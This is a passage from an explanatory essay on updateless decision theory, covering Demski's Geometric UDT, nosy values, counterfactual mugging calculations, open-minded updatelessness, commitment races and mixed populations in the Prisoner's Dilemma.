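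Combined outcomes can also make it hard to distinguish how likely a world is from how much the agent cares about it. cousin_it mentioned the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier waking. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket for c that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Always buying earns her 1 − c on heads and −2c on tails. If she gives the two worlds equal weight and counts all the money, she buys whenever c is below 1/3. If she instead counts her average per waking, she loses only c on tails and buys whenever c is below 1/2. Her apparent probability of heads therefore depends on whether she counts her total or average winnings.

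An agent of this kind need not be Bayesian. Its utility for a combined outcome might be the lowest payoff in any world. If the worlds include the results of a coin toss, it takes (2,2) from the three bets, because tossing the coin leads to a payoff of 1 in two of the four cases. As Wei Dai observed, we can split an agent's preferences into probabilities and utilities if what it wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. That condition does not follow from taking Pareto improvements.

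Demski seems right to reply that one would still be relying on Pareto improvements. The approach can represent influence because the combined outcome includes how paying affects the heads world, but policies can be compared only if each leads to a definite combined outcome.

### Values that care about other worlds

Demski also asked what happens if the agent is uncertain about its own values. One set of values may include preferences about what happens in worlds where a different set is correct. Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, called such values nosy neighbours.

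cousin_it illustrated the idea with someone who thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and adds that eating them would have been wrong even if Zeus had said they had none. cousin_it found this irrational. A reply in the thread defended it with a darker case. If you learnt of a universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good, you might reasonably hope for an accident that reversed their values.

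Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) gives an example in which a powerful machine will discover, within seconds of starting, whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely beforehand. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If each set of values applies only to the world where humans hold it, making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 95 on average, while the next best policy, always making rainbows, is worth 50. An updateless machine therefore learns what humans value and acts on it.

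Now suppose that both sets of values are nosy and care about the two worlds equally:

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The updateless machine now always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies. This policy still has the highest average if each set of values divides a fixed amount of concern between the two worlds, because every number in the table halves. In 2018, however, Demski had thought it plausible that nosiness would limit itself, since caring about other worlds leaves less concern for one's own.

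Demski argues that a value can depend on what happens in a world that isn't actual, odd as that may seem, because the actual world can contain facts about the other one, for instance if somebody simulates it in detail. Someone who cares about patterns in a mathematical game, whether or not anyone plays it, already has values of this kind. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he does not want to give such values a probability of zero.

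### Geometric UDT

Demski proposes treating the possibilities as parties to a negotiation. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from what each party would get without an agreement. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below that baseline, it selects the one with the largest product of gains over the baseline. If Ann and Ben divide 10 units and would otherwise get nothing, the product is x(10 − x), where x is Ann's share, and it is largest when each gets 5. If Ann would instead get 2 without an agreement, the product is (x − 2)(10 − x), and she gets 6.

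Doubling all of Ann's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, so the same outcome is still best. Unlike equal weighting, the rule therefore doesn't require a common scale for the parties' utilities.

In Geometric UDT, the agent first divides its prior into hypotheses. The baseline is the policy that an updating agent would follow, under which a hypothesis gains more control as it becomes more probable. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

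Π over H of [ E(U | H, π) − E(U | H, baseline) ],

where Π means that we multiply the terms for all the hypotheses H. Each term is the extra utility that the agent expects from π, compared with updating, if H is true. No term may be negative, since otherwise two losses would multiply to a positive number, as a reader of the post pointed out.

Demski also considers weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which one can do by raising its gain to the power of that probability. He thinks this would make the result depend less on how the agent divides up its prior. If a hypothesis were split into two identical halves, the halves together would have the same effect as the original.

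In the puppy example, the baseline is to make what humans value, which is worth 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. Any policy that increases one of these numbers reduces the other, so no Pareto improvement on the baseline exists, and the agent doesn't fill a world with rainbows when its humans love puppies. Trade is possible if the worlds differ in which good they can produce more of. Suppose each world could produce 100 units of value in the good its own humans want, or 200 in the good wanted in the other world. If each world produced the good wanted in the other, the value under each hypothesis would be 200 instead of 100.

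Under Demski's conditions the chosen policy is undominated across the hypotheses, so by the complete class theorem it maximises expected utility under some prior. He calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which expresses the agent's actual beliefs. For the nosy puppies and rainbows, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 and rainbows 9/19. All four policies then have the same expected utility, so the chosen policy is optimal under the fair prior, but it is the bargaining that explains why it was chosen over the other three.

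A reader objected that if neither set of values depends on which world is actual, making rainbows everywhere is correct, because rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that people have true values, even if they don't know them, and that Geometric UDT is better by those values whatever they are. This is true compared with updating, since no hypothesis does worse than it would under updating, but not compared with always making rainbows, which is worth 200 instead of 100 if people value rainbows. In an earlier draft of his reply, which he included in the comment, Demski seemed to accept that tying the machine's values to ours is worthwhile only if our values are not nosy.

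### The mugging with two sets of hypotheses

Demski's post does not apply the rule to counterfactual mugging. The calculation is short, and its result depends on whether the coin separates the hypotheses.

First, let heads and tails be the two hypotheses. An updating agent refuses to pay, so the baseline is 0 under both. Suppose the agent pays with probability q, and Omega gives it the $10,000 with the same probability on heads. It gains 10,000q under heads and loses 100q under tails. Any q above zero leaves the tails hypothesis below its baseline, so the agent refuses, however large the prize.

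Suppose instead that the hypotheses concern something unrelated to the coin, such as whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and that money is equally useful under both. Each hypothesis then includes an even chance of heads, so paying is worth 4,950 under either one, against a baseline of 0. The product of the gains is 4,950², or 24,502,500. Partial payment would make the product smaller, so the agent pays in full.

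Both results fit what Demski says about his rule. In the first calculation, refusing is undominated, but it maximises expected utility only if the probability of heads is at most 1/101. The agent's honest probability is 1/2, so the fair prior here differs from the honest one. In the second calculation, paying is also optimal under the honest prior. In the symmetric mugging, the agent pays even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, because always paying gives each of them 9,900.

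Weighting the hypotheses by probability doesn't change the first result, because a loss under any hypothesis, however unlikely, still excludes a policy. Suppose Omega repeats the mugging with twenty different coins, and every sequence of heads and tails is a separate hypothesis. Always paying is worth 99,000 on average, but it is excluded because it costs 2,000 if all the coins land tails, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

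Demski's 2026 essay "Coherent care" suggests separating the hypotheses by the facts on which the agent's values depend. He calls uncertainty about these facts moral uncertainty. An agent with only one hypothesis is fully updateless, while an agent whose hypotheses are divided finely enough updates like an ordinary Bayesian. On this view, an agent that wants money only in the actual world may refuse to pay Omega, because it treats the result of the toss as part of what it should care about. Demski says he has not completely worked out this view.

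The essay also gives a reason to avoid pure updating in some cases. Demski thinks that a single agent's decisions should share a purpose, and that an available Pareto improvement for all of them is a sign of conflict. An agent that always refuses to pay in the symmetric mugging shows this conflict, because refusing after either result saves $100 but loses $10,000 in the case where the coin lands the other way.

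### Hypotheses with opposed utilities

Demski acknowledges a flaw in Geometric UDT. Suppose the agent could gain 10 under each of two hypotheses, but two more hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, so neither can gain without putting the other below its baseline. Their gains are both zero, and the product of all four gains is 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0. Updating also has a product of zero, so the rule ranks the two policies equally, although the first is a Pareto improvement on updating.

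Leaving out of the product any hypothesis that cannot gain easily repairs this simple case. It doesn't help if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because then no policy is a Pareto improvement on any other. Demski expects such broad sets of hypotheses to be common in machine learning. He suggests that the policy might have to be Pareto-optimal only for a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the correct human values. Garrabrant had the same problem with the bystander Carl in his bargaining model, but he could set Carl aside because Ann and Ben did not depend on him. Hypotheses about what a single agent should value have no such obvious order of dependence.

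### Geometric rationality and open-mindedness

The name Geometric UDT comes from Garrabrant's geometric rationality, which replaces some of the ordinary averages in decision theory with geometric ones. To take a geometric average, we raise each payoff to the power of its probability and multiply the results. If the two worlds are equally likely, the bets (1,10) and (10,1) each have a geometric average of √10, or about 3.16. If we toss a fair coin to choose between the bets and take the ordinary average over the coin first, the payoff is 5.5 in each world, so the geometric average is also 5.5.

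An agent that used this average would strictly prefer tossing the coin to either bet. An expected utility maximiser never has such a preference, because a mixture cannot have higher expected utility than the best of its parts. Demski calls the connection with his own proposal weak because a Geometric UDT agent still maximises expected utility under its fair prior. But when the hypotheses are weighted by probability, the agent maximises a geometric average of the gains.

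The proposal also makes an earlier idea about priors precise. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have not thought of every relevant possibility. They propose that if such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility after committing to a policy, it should revise its prior to include that possibility and use the revised prior to reassess its commitment.

For example, suppose Alice has decided to pay Omega. She then realises that she might instead meet a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to anyone else. Readers of Nesov's post called this predictor No-mega. Let p be the probability she should have given to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and refusing has an expected value of $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, so if Alice thinks the two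 predictors are equally likely, she should now refuse.

This differs from updating, because Alice still counts the heads world after seeing tails. She asks which commitment she would have made if she had been aware of No-mega from the start. *Open-minded updatelessness* contrasts this with sticking to the judgement of her less aware self. One reader thought such revisions might break the rule that an agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. The reply was that they need not break the version of the rule that applies when awareness grows.

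Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, begins with a version of the mugging in which Omega repeatedly asks for payment on the same coin toss. Each payment has an expected value of $4,950 under the original prior, so a strictly updateless agent pays every time. After a hundred visits it has lost $10,000, even though it knew all along that the coin had landed tails. This loss is the price of a good policy if the prior was sensible, but if the prior was a mistake, the agent has no way to find that out by its own standards. Demski later said that this essay mostly supplied the motivation and that Geometric UDT was meant to supply the concrete proposal.

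### Priors, commitment races and coordination

An updateless agent relies on its prior much more than an updating one. An updating agent that starts with a poor prior can often recover as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps evaluating its policy by the original prior. In "Coherent care", Demski counts this as a drawback. A causal or evidential theorist needs only the agent's present beliefs to recommend an action, whereas an updateless theorist also needs to know what the agent should have believed at the start.

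The prior is especially hard to choose for mathematical facts. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If the prior gives odd and even equal probability, the agent should pay. If the prior already includes the fact that the digit is odd, the agent should refuse. Both priors seem defensible, the first because nobody knew the digit without calculating it, and the second because the digit could not have been different.

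Other updateless agents cause a further problem. Committing to a policy in advance can benefit an agent if others respond to it. Suppose Ann and Ben each demand a share of 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Ann thinks that Ben will learn her policy and adapt to it with probability q, and that otherwise he has already committed to demanding 9. Demanding 9 gives her an expected 9q units. Taking whatever Ben leaves gives her 1, because Ben will also demand 9 if he adapts to that policy. So she should demand 9 if q is above 1/9.

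Ben can reason in the same way, and then both get nothing. If Ann later learns that Ben has committed to demanding 9, she would settle for 1 if she updates, but would still demand 9 if she is updateless. Each of them would also do better by committing first, ideally before learning anything about the other, which creates a commitment race. Macé and his co-authors worry that such a race might push early advanced AI systems to adopt an updateless policy before they have thought of the relevant possibilities. Partly for this reason, Macé and his co-authors want commitments to be open to revision.

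One commenter replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since learning something does not by itself make it abandon a good policy. That is true of a single agent with a sound prior, but it does not help Ann and Ben, whose policies conflict because each expects the other to adapt.

Updateless agents can also do worse than others in a mixed population. Suppose agents meet in pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for the two copies, and neither can tell which kind the other is. If 95 per cent are updateless and 5 per cent are causal theorists, the updateless agents cooperate. Their choices match, so they average 1.9 by cooperating and would get only 1 by defecting. The causal theorists defect and average 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9, so they have no reason to become updateless.

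A reader suggested that this has less to do with decision theory than with the size of the groups, because a small group can always profit by defecting against a large one that cooperates. Wei Dai answered that a few updateless agents could not exploit a majority of causal theorists in this way, because the majority would defect. He had seen updateless decision theory as a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he later wrote that he was no longer sure it was on the right track.
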